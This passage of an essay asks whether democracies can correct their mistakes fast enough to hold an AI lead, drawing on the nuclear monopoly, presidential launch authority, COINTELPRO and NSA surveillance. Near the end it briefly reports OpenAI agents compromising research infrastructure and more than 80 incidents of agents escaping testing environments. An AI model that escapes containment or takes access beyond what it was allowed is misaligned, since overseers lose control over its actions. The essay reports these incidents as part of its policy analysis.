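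The shortage of bombs and the strength of the Red Army probably explain most of America's restraint up to 1948, but less of it afterwards. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* lists 1,005 American warheads for 1952, when the Soviet Union had few bombs and poor means of delivering them to America. By then Chinese troops had killed thousands of Americans in Korea, yet Truman didn't use nuclear weapons. His restraint is real evidence for advocates of a democratic lead, although it comes from after the monopoly.

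War-weariness was also partly a democratic constraint. Soldiers and their families wanted the army to come home in 1945, and politicians who wanted to be reelected listened. But this pressure worked because occupying Russia would have required millions of those soldiers.

### The Baruch Plan

America offered to give up its monopoly. Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war, advised Truman to share control of the bomb with the Soviet Union and Britain, as Allison (2024) recalls in an essay on AI. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority that would own the materials and plants needed for atomic weapons. They reasoned that scientists who ran the industry would be better placed to notice cheating than outside inspectors.

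Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. His main change, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, was to add "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could veto. America would destroy its bombs only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build any, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, banning the bomb first and enforcing the ban later. Neither side changed its position. On 31 December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless.

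Better American terms might not have changed the outcome. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

The American nuclear monopoly is an awkward precedent for the entente strategy. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs and could also offer incentives to cooperate, but the Soviet Union chose to build its own bomb instead.

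On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending an American monopoly that had lasted a little over four years. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Wolk (2000), in *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, recounts that the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, preferred for a while to believe that a Soviet laboratory had blown up by accident.

### How the president came to decide alone

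Truman had little to do with the order for the first atomic attacks. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote it, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it. A 1943 agreement also required Britain's consent. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. The army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he couldn't bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* treats this restriction as the origin of sole presidential authority, the rule that the president alone decides whether America uses nuclear weapons.

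The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 reinforced the rule. Congress gave the bombs to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed, and let the president transfer weapons to the armed forces as he saw fit. The act didn't say who could order their use, but in practice custody settled the question, because the air force could not drop bombs until the president transferred them. In July 1948 the defence secretary asked for the whole stockpile, with the unanimous support of the service chiefs. Truman refused, telling them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon". He gave the armed forces no complete weapons until 1951, and never more than nine. A review of Wellerstein's book for the Society for U.S. Intellectual History links that transfer to an unspoken bargain, in which Truman showed his support for the military in exchange for dismissing General Douglas MacArthur.

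In September 1948 the National Security Council put in writing that the president would decide whether to use the bomb "when he considers such decision to be required". Congress never voted on this. Two years later the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise the bomb's use, although no such law existed. Britain also lost its right to consent to the bomb's use. This was first reduced to a right to be consulted, which lapsed in 1948. In December 1950 Truman promised Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, only that he desired to keep him informed.

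Truman had wanted this power to stop generals from using the bomb too readily. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces how later governments defended it for nearly the opposite reason, that a president must be able to launch quickly. By the time Dwight Eisenhower left office in 1961, the armed forces held about 90% of more than 18,000 weapons, and commanders had advance permission to use them in some circumstances. The rule is still in force 78 years after the council wrote it down, although 61% of Americans in a poll that Knight-Boyle cites said they were uncomfortable with it. A temporary order from one president became a lasting change in who can start a nuclear war, with very little input from voters. There may be no better arrangement, in which case the country has not failed to fix a mistake.

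### Secrecy and the Oppenheimer hearing

The 1946 Act also made data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons secret from creation, whoever produced the data, until the commission chose to release them. The maximum penalty for disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States was death.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave Congress some oversight by creating a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and requiring the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully informed. Yet in a 1949 speech Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman and the Act's main author, said that only the commissioners, senior military officers and "a few others" knew whether America had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes the speech. Voters who chose between Truman and Thomas Dewey in 1948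 therefore had no way to judge whether the government was building too many bombs or too few.

Officials could also use secrecy against expert critics. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and he chaired the commission's scientific advisers when they recommended against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in October 1949. Truman overruled them three months later, after an almost entirely secret debate among officials. In 1954 the commission held a hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. His lawyer could not see some of the evidence against him, and the FBI had listened in on the two men's conversations. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against him, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners dropped that reason and upheld the result by four votes to one, citing his character and associations.

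This partly resembles the treatment of Peng Dehuai after Lushan. But Oppenheimer kept his job running a research institute in Princeton, and the government published the transcript within weeks, so the public could read the case and argue about it. The Energy Department annulled the decision in December 2022, 68 years later, which was too late to help Oppenheimer or anyone who had kept quiet after seeing what happened to him.

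### Did the bomb weaken the constitution?

In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills traces the modern presidency back to the Manhattan Project and argues that the change damaged American government. The project spent about $2 billion while only a handful of members of Congress knew what it was for, and Wills argues that it became a model for later covert programmes. Because a president might have to launch nuclear weapons within minutes, Americans also came to see him as the permanent commander in chief of the whole country, although the constitution makes him commander only of its armed forces. Congress and the courts then deferred to presidents on matters that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

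Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, makes a more radical argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). In her account, the Constitution requires Congress to consent to a war by declaring it and the population to consent by fighting it. She therefore reads the Second Amendment, the right to bear arms, as a way of spreading military power among citizens. A leader who wants a conventional war must persuade a great many people, and soldiers who disagree can refuse to fight or desert. With nuclear weapons, a few people can kill millions without persuading anyone. Scarry concludes that these weapons are incompatible with democracy and that countries must eliminate them.

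Wills's explanation is open to doubt because presidents took extraordinary powers before the atomic bomb existed. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge imprisonment in court, and Franklin Roosevelt interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. The Cold War, with its large standing army and permanent intelligence agencies, would probably have strengthened the presidency even without the bomb. Other checks on presidents kept working. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, but he returned them eight weeks later when the Supreme Court ruled against him. Richard Nixon had to resign in 1974 even though he had sole authority over more than 20,000 warheads.

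The Korean War is also a problem for Scarry's argument. Congress has not declared war since 1942, and Truman went into Korea without a declaration. He fought with conventional forces, so he needed the cooperation of a great many soldiers, but he still did not ask Congress first.

Her point about consent is stronger. A nuclear launch still depends on people, but the air force selects and trains crews to carry out the order promptly. In 1973 Harold Hering, a major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force eventually discharged him.

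### What carries over to AI

The steel case also illustrates what is wrong with the AI analogy. By the Energy Department's count, Truman had 841 atomic weapons in 1952. They were no use to him against the Supreme Court, because a bomb can't run a steel mill, arrest a judge, police a city or win an election. Nuclear weapons never came close to freeing an American president from dependence on other Americans, so the survival of democracy after 1945 is weak evidence that it would survive a technology that might do so.

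This difference is central to an online debate about superintelligence. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls a superintelligence could defeat both the army and Congress. Democracy would then survive only if that person or group allowed it, whichever country built the system. A commenter replied that people had drawn the same conclusion about nuclear weapons, and that the result was ugly and dangerous but not totalitarian. The commenter added that overwhelming force did not give America stable control of Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq.

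These are good examples of the limits of firepower, but those limits would matter much less if AI could replace soldiers and officials. The commenter's stronger reply is that data centres would still need energy and workers from the surrounding country. If this dependence lasts, the nuclear precedent becomes more relevant.

Two further differences make AI look harder to contain. America's nuclear monopoly ended within about four years whatever Washington did, whereas a lead in AI might keep growing, as Amodei warns. Truman could also leave the bombs with a civilian agency, out of his generals' hands, because bombs have no everyday use. Governments and companies will want to use their most capable AI all the time, so there is no obvious way to keep it locked away.

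The domestic history carries over better to AI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* warns of a "Manhattan Trap", part of which is that superintelligence may undermine the democracy it was meant to defend. The bomb did this in a limited way, through secrecy and a president's emergency order that stayed in force after the emergency ended. The president gained sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons even though a permanent committee of Congress oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission and the Senate had to confirm its members, which is one of the safeguards Aschenbrenner wants for a national AI project.

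## How long the United States took to correct secret surveillance

Franklin Roosevelt's government interned Japanese Americans openly, so they knew who had locked them up and could go to court. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the final report of a Senate investigation into the intelligence agencies, contrasted such measures with covert ones. Someone harmed by a secret programme may never suspect the government, and so never challenge it. Voters also can't punish a policy they have never heard of.

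Twice since the 1950s, American agencies have spied on Americans in secret for years before the country found out and partly stopped them. The United States is a rich, long-established democracy with a free press, so these cases are a fairly easy test of whether democracies can correct secret mistakes.

### COINTELPRO

In August 1956 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began a campaign against the American Communist Party that it called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". The Supreme Court had recently made it very hard to prosecute Communists, so the FBI decided to disrupt the party instead.

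According to the Church Committee's staff report *COINTELPRO* (1976), the FBI approved 2,370 actions over the next 15 years. Agents sent anonymous letters accusing activists of adultery, tried to get people sacked, and had the tax authorities audit a professor to distract him from politics. They also spread false rumours that members of violent groups were police informers. The head of the FBI's racial intelligence section was sure that nobody in the groups he dealt with had been killed as a result. Asked whether that was luck or planning, he answered, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure." The targets came to include the Ku Klux Klan, the student left and black organisations, among them Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which the FBI classed as a "hate group".

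Elections did not stop COINTELPRO, which ran under four presidents from both parties. The FBI gave several attorneys general and, in 1958, the cabinet some hint of what it was doing, but there is no record that any of them asked to know more. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing. Another said that, as a matter of political reality, he could not have stopped it.

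Presidents also used the FBI for political purposes. Lyndon Johnson had it check its files on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election. This kind of spying is worse than an ordinary policy mistake because it can weaken the people who might replace the government.

In March 1971 burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed the files they stole to newspapers and politicians. The FBI never caught them. Seven weeks later it ended COINTELPRO "for security reasons", but the order still let agents propose similar actions case by case. The Church Committee found three later examples of such actions and couldn't rule out more, because that would have meant searching over 500,000 case files.

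One of the stolen documents carried the unexplained word COINTELPRO. Carl Stern, a reporter for the television network NBC, sued for the records to find out what it meant. The House Judiciary Committee's *FBI Counterintelligence Programs*, the transcript of a hearing in November 1974, describes the 18-month court battle it took to get them. In June 1974 the committee's chairman asked Congress's own auditors to review the FBI's operations, and nearly six months later they still had no access. The Justice Department's internal inquiry relied on summaries the FBI had written and missed five operations.

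### The Church Committee and the law of 1978

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been spying on opponents of the Vietnam War. Just over five weeks later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* reports that the investigation, led by Senator Frank Church, interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents in 16 months. The investigators' most useful source on the CIA was the agency's own list of its misdeeds, known as the "Family Jewels".

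The Church Committee found much more than COINTELPRO. The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters. From 1947 to 1975, the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies. The FBI had at one point listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. The committee concluded that many of the illegal or abusive operations ended only after Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to.

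The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the attorney general, Edward Levi, wrote guidelines for the FBI. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 required the government to get warrants from a new, secret court before it wiretapped people in the United States for foreign intelligence. These were substantial reforms, but Congress never passed a law defining what the FBI could do domestically, so the FBI's work there depended on guidelines, which later attorneys general loosened.

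### From the secret programmes of 2001 to Snowden

In October 2001, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. He also let it collect, in bulk, records of who had phoned whom, when and for how long.

Some checks inside the government worked. In 2004 Justice Department leaders refused to certify part of the programme as lawful and prepared to resign, and Bush changed it. The public heard nothing about this. That year Thomas Tamm, a department lawyer, called the New York Times from a payphone. The paper had a draft of the story before the November presidential election but held it at the government's request, so Americans re-elected Bush without knowing about the programme. The National Constitution Center's *Looking back at the Church Committee* credits James Risen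 and Eric Lichtblau with revealing in 2005 that the government had bypassed the FISA court.

In January 2007 the administration agreed to put the wiretapping under the court's supervision. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a lasting one in July 2008. The 2008 law created Section 702 of FISA, which let the agencies target foreigners abroad without a court order for each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court instead reviewed the government's general procedures once a year. Agencies could still pick up an American's side of a conversation with a foreign target. The 2008 law also gave immunity from lawsuits to the phone companies that had helped the NSA. Barack Obama, then running for president, voted for the law.

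Congress had therefore legalised much of what the newspaper had exposed. A democracy may decide, after public debate, to keep a policy it first learned of through a leak. Shielding the companies from lawsuits is harder to defend, because those lawsuits were one of the few ways to get a court to rule on whether the original programme had been legal.

The bulk collection of phone records stayed secret for much longer. In 2006 the FISA court, which Congress had set up to prevent abuses of secret surveillance, approved the collection of almost everyone's records, on a reading of the Patriot Act that the government kept classified. Members of the Senate's intelligence committee knew about the programme but could not disclose it. One of them, Ron Wyden, warned in 2011 that when Americans learned how the government had interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". In March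 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and Wyden, who knew the answer was false, could not contradict it in public.

The ordinary courts also had difficulty reviewing secret surveillance. In February 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone was monitoring them. The Church Committee had described this problem in 1976.

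Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of classified documents in 2013. The first article, that June, revealed the phone records programme. In January 2014 Obama promised to end the programme in its existing form, and an official oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. The USA FREEDOM Act, passed the next month, left the records with the phone companies and made the government ask for specific ones.

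In September 2020 a second appeals court ruled that the bulk collection had been unlawful, but it upheld the convictions of the four men who had brought the case. The ruling came nearly 19 years after the collection began. By then Snowden was living in Russia to avoid trial for espionage.

### Where the time went

The table divides the years it took to correct each programme into concealment, dispute and legislation. The concealment stage ended when newspapers first published leaked or stolen information about the programme. The dispute stage ended when a formal inquiry or the administration accepted that the practice had to change, in April 1976, January 2007 and January 2014. The legislation stage ended when the president signed a new law.

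| Programme | Concealment | Dispute | Legislation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO, 1956–1978 | 14.6 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 22.2 |
| Warrantless wiretapping, 2001–2008 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Bulk phone records, 2001–2015 | 11.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 13.7 |

Some of these dates are debatable. The FBI officially ended COINTELPRO in 1971, and the 1978 law dealt with wiretaps rather than poison-pen letters. USA Today reported in 2006 that the NSA had a huge database of phone calls, but the government wouldn't confirm it. The 2008 law is a correction only in the sense that it replaced a secret practice with a public rule.

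Secrecy took up most of the time in every case. The NSA's collection of telegrams, for example, went on for 28 years. Once the public knew about a programme, the country took between two and eight years to change the law, and it got faster over time. But the table probably makes the United States look better than it should, because it can only include programmes that somebody eventually exposed.

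### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, which it did in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The main dispute is over the FBI's warrantless searches of the collected material for Americans' communications. In April 2024 the House of Representatives split 212 to 212 on requiring a warrant, so the proposal failed. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* cites a 2019 appeals court opinion and a 2024 district court ruling that support a warrant requirement, but the FISA court has rejected such a requirement.

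The expiry date seems to have done some good. The FISA court had found that FBI staff searched for protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI tightened its rules, and Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures into law in 2024. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The change came from a court with access to the records and from officials who needed Congress to vote for a renewal, rather than from a leaker.

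Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after efforts to renew it failed. The Washington Times (2026) reported two extensions in April, of 10 and then 45 days. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, as temporary head of the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. News From The States reported that this stopped the negotiations because Democrats wanted someone they could trust in the post.

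The surveillance continued anyway, because the FISA court had approved another year of it in March and the court's orders stay in force until they expire, in this case on 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service also describes a letter from two Republican committee chairmen who wanted officials to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Surveillance would then rest on the president's own authority, as it did under Bush in 2001.

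Congress has been debating this without a public copy of the court's March opinion. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the government was almost two weeks late in releasing it. The privacy group EPIC, which says the opinion describes "major compliance problems", sued for it on 24 November.

Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees were pushing for a renewal before the newly elected Congress meets. Wyden told him that real reform had never felt so close. The government has a serious case for renewal, since it says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws partly on Section 702. But it is asking legislators to accept that case while it withholds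 the court's latest account of the agencies' conduct. A warrant rule, even if adopted, would protect only Americans.

### Did the system work?

There is a good case that democratic error correction worked. Every one of these programmes ended or changed without a revolution. Newspapers printed the secrets and stayed in business. Stern got his documents because a judge ordered their release. In China, no newspaper could have taken up Peng Dehuai's cause after he criticised the Great Leap. The reforms of the 1970s also helped later critics. Officials could object that Bush's wiretapping was illegal because Congress had passed a law against it in 1978.

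The other view is that Americans were lucky. The people responsible for supervising the agencies started hardly any of these corrections. Burglars happened to pick an office that held a revealing document, and a reporter happened to be curious about one word. Risen's newspaper finally printed the wiretapping story when he was about to publish it in a book.

People who spoke out also suffered for it. FBI agents raided Tamm's house, and he spent years under investigation. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, first took his concerns about waste and illegality to official investigators and congressional staff. He later spoke to a reporter, and prosecutors brought charges that could have put him in prison for 35 years. The case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The corrections also came too late for many of the victims, including Martin Luther King, who died three years before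 the burglary.

Both views are largely right, because they describe different stages. American institutions responded fairly well once secret surveillance was disclosed, but they were bad at disclosing it themselves. So for secret mistakes, the advocates' claim that a democracy can correct itself depends heavily on someone with access to the secret being willing to reveal it. That was usually an insider, such as Tamm or Snowden. Even the burglars relied on records that FBI staff had written and left in a filing cabinet.

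### When AI does the work

Democracies already use AI in ways that are hard to supervise. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems, four from countries that standard indexes class as democracies (the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel) and two from China and Russia. It found that systems in both groups had features that help authoritarian practices, such as merged databases and weak oversight.

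The company Flock Safety runs licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 US cities. Police officers must record why they search the data, but the reasons they enter are often too vague to audit. The Israeli army used a system called Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. Officially, analysts reviewed each recommendation, but investigative reports found that they spent about 20 seconds checking that the target was male.

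Officials formally shut down only one of the six, an Amsterdam system for detecting welfare fraud. Tests had found that it was more likely to flag innocent applicants if they were not Dutch. The Israeli army may also have stopped using Lavender, partly because of international pressure. The other four systems are expanding.

Six cases can't establish how often democracies correct such systems, especially since Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left features that restrain it for later work. But the Amsterdam system was also the one outsiders knew most about. The city had published its pilot results and worked with independent evaluators. Flock may face a correction too, since Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) refers to a "widespread outcry" over its cameras.

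More capable AI could make disclosure much rarer by reducing the number of people who know about a secret programme. COINTELPRO needed agents in dozens of field offices, as well as supervisors, typists and filing clerks. In a made-up example, 1,000 people know enough to expose a programme, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. On average, somebody will talk after about ten years. If AI lets 50 people run the same programme, the average wait is about 200 years. In reality, some people are more likely to talk than others, and a government that needed only 50 could choose the most loyal, which would make the wait longer still.

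The outcome may be less extreme, because AI systems need engineers and data centres, often at private companies, and some of those employees might talk. Digital files are also much easier to copy than paper ones, which is how one contractor could take so many. Whether the AI systems themselves should refuse or report illegal work depends on how their developers build them.

AI could also read everything the agencies collect. In the past they gathered far more than their staff could look at, which gave people some protection. The proposed warrant rule for Section 702 applies when an official searches for an American. A system that read every message as it arrived could bring an American to the FBI's attention without anyone typing a name. It isn't clear that the rule would cover this, and the FBI's count of its searches would then mean very little. Mass surveillance of Americans was one of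 the issues in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

The same ability would help a government find its critics before they could publish anything. Tamm used a payphone so that nobody could trace the call to him. With phone records, camera footage and the movements of every employee who knew the secret, an AI system might need only minutes to identify the caller.

AI could also help investigators. The Church Committee had up to 150 staff and 110,000 documents, which AI could now read in a day. It could also check all 500,000 of the FBI's case files for operations like COINTELPRO. But the committee got its documents because President Gerald Ford had promised to cooperate. Better tools would not have helped Congress's auditors in 1974, because the FBI wouldn't let them see the files.

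## Elections and laws against the speed of AI development

The United States took between two and eight years to change the law even after newspapers exposed the surveillance programmes. Many supporters of a democratic lead expect the most important events of an intelligence explosion to take less time than that. If they are right, a democracy could keep its elections, courts and free press and still correct its worst mistakes too late.

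### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans, or roughly twentyfold a year. At that rate, AI would go from doing 1% as much research as humans to doing four times as much in two years.

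Several trends drive this growth. The computing power used to train leading models has grown by a factor of about 4.5 each year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training run add another factor of three.

Making a century of progress in a decade requires much less growth than this. Research effort that grows by 5% a year for 100 years ends up about 130 times as large. To grow as much in ten years, it would have to increase by 63% a year. So if equal growth in effort brings equal progress, the scenario could happen even if AI fell far short of current trends.

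To show how much faster development would affect politics, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. After the real crisis, his brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they'd had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

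If elections stay on the ordinary calendar, the first presidential election of the period is in November 1928, a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. By then a single president has dealt with the Depression, the Second World War and the Korean War, and America's nuclear monopoly has lasted five months, with no election during that time. The winner governs through Vietnam, Watergate, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the attacks of 11 September. The next presidential election comes just after the invasion of Iraq.

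### Where the scenario is weakest

The step from faster research to faster events is the hardest to defend, because ten times as many inventions wouldn't mean ten times as many wars and recessions. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up less where it depends on slow or expensive experiments, as in drug development. Politics has its own limits, since armies still take time to move, and when a foreign government takes a month to decide, everyone else has that month too.

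A second version of the story partly allows for this. In it, technology advances at its historical pace, but people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. This version seems closer to the real problem, and it's less alarming because everyone's adversaries have the same limited time awake.

The scenario also depends on AI taking over nearly all of the research. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most five times faster, however quickly AI did the rest. The growth estimates are also uncertain, with a 90% confidence range of 1.5 to 11.8 times for the yearly growth of training compute from 2022 to 2024.

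### How fast AI research is moving now

AI research itself will probably speed up first, and some evidence about this now comes from inside OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how much its coding agents contribute to its research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that the increase may partly reflect changes in which tasks its researchers hand over, not only better agents.

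METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has looked at a different measure, called pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss on its own code for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall as much in a four-year presidential term as it would have in 28 years at the old rate.

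Extending the line that far would be a mistake, because the fast stretch covers only a few models and less than a year. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, offers the more mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and used two years of ordinary human research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Since the figure missed so much of that progress, it could easily exaggerate the current pace.

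Agents seem to be weaker at deciding what to research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' judgement and credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

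It is less clear how much all this speeds up AI development as a whole. The Rundown AI also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. That is a large change in a short time, but well short of tenfold.

### How much AI progress fits into one term

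Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. The European Union's AI Act has taken longer than either to apply in full. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

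The table shows how much AI development would fit into each period at recent rates. The first row uses OpenAI's 13 models in the four years since GPT-3.5. The second uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that this length doubles about every 3.5 months.

| | House term (2 years) | Presidential term (4 years) | AI Act, proposal to December 2027 | AI Act, proposal to August 2028 |
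|---|---|---|---|---|
| New OpenAI models | 6 or 7 | 13 | 22 | 24 |
| Doublings of task length | 7 | 14 | 23 | 25 |

The larger numbers are not forecasts. Fourteen doublings would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person about eight years of full-time work, and the estimated doubling rate comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. The 13 models also span fewer than 13 generations, since OpenAI's version numbers have only gone from 3.5 to 6.2. But even at half the pace, 11 new models would appear between the proposal of a law like the AI Act and the start of its first high-risk duties. Lawfare notes a related problem with American bills, whose definitions of AI may not fit the models that exist when the bills take effect.

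The EU can sometimes legislate faster. The amendment that postponed the duties took about eight months from proposal to law, though a law that gives companies more time is easier to pass.

In an earlier September report with the same title, OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is five months before the last of the AI Act's high-risk duties begin and eight months before the next US presidential election.

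A lead in AI might also be too short to include an election. US House elections are held every 24 months, so a six-month lead starting at a random time would have a one in four chance of including a federal election, and a 12-month lead would have an even chance. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only a 24-month lead would guarantee an election.

### Acting fast and correcting fast

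Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, thinks technology and political crises might eventually move about ten times faster than in the past (Gultasli's 2026 interview, *Tom Davidson*). A one-day delay in a government decision would then do as much harm as a ten-day delay does now. He worries that democracies would respond by handing power to a trusted leader who could act quickly, which he considers extremely dangerous.

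One reply is that democracies already have fast procedures. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2 trillion relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over COVID. The Supreme Court made Truman give back the steel mills eight weeks after he seized them. In 2026, a federal judge granted Anthropic an injunction against the Pentagon within weeks.

The relief package shows that a democracy can act fast, but not that it can correct its errors fast. Emergency powers can create errors that ordinary procedures take years to undo. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September, and the government later relied on it to collect phone records in bulk until 2015.

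The court cases are better evidence for the reply, because in both a judge stopped a government action. But a court can act only after someone who knows about a problem brings a case. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. California didn't sue the company until November, when its attorney general asked a court to order safeguards over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from testing environments.

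Davidson expects outsiders to find out even less during an intelligence explosion. New data centres are hard to hide, but a company could improve its algorithms very quickly without the public noticing. It might also keep its best models for its own research instead of releasing them. A long period of concealment would then delay any correction, as it did with secret surveillance, which was so hard to stop for that reason.

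Legislators could make fast action safer by having every emergency power expire early unless they vote to keep it. These votes would have to come much more often than usual. In 2024, Congress renewed the surveillance powers in Section 702 for two years, which is short by its standards but long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to double about seven times. Legislators would also have to close the loophole that let surveillance under Section 702 continue after the law had lapsed.

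The delay matters most when a mistake is hard to reverse. The next Congress can fix a badly written rule about who pays when an AI system causes damage, but it may not be able to undo a decision to give one official command of a robotic army. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many hard-to-reverse decisions to arrive in quick succession, and they want the institutions for handling them to be in place beforehand. The next election would come too late for those decisions, so a democracy's main advantage is that someone may be able to object before the leader acts.

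Autocracies also suffer from haste, which is partly why the Great Leap Forward and the sudden end of zero-COVID did harm. A dictator can usually act sooner than a parliament, but this only helps if the decision is right, and frightened officials are slow to report that it's wrong. Speed is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that a democratic winner could fix its mistakes than to the claim that it would make fewer terrible ones.

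### Using AI to speed up government

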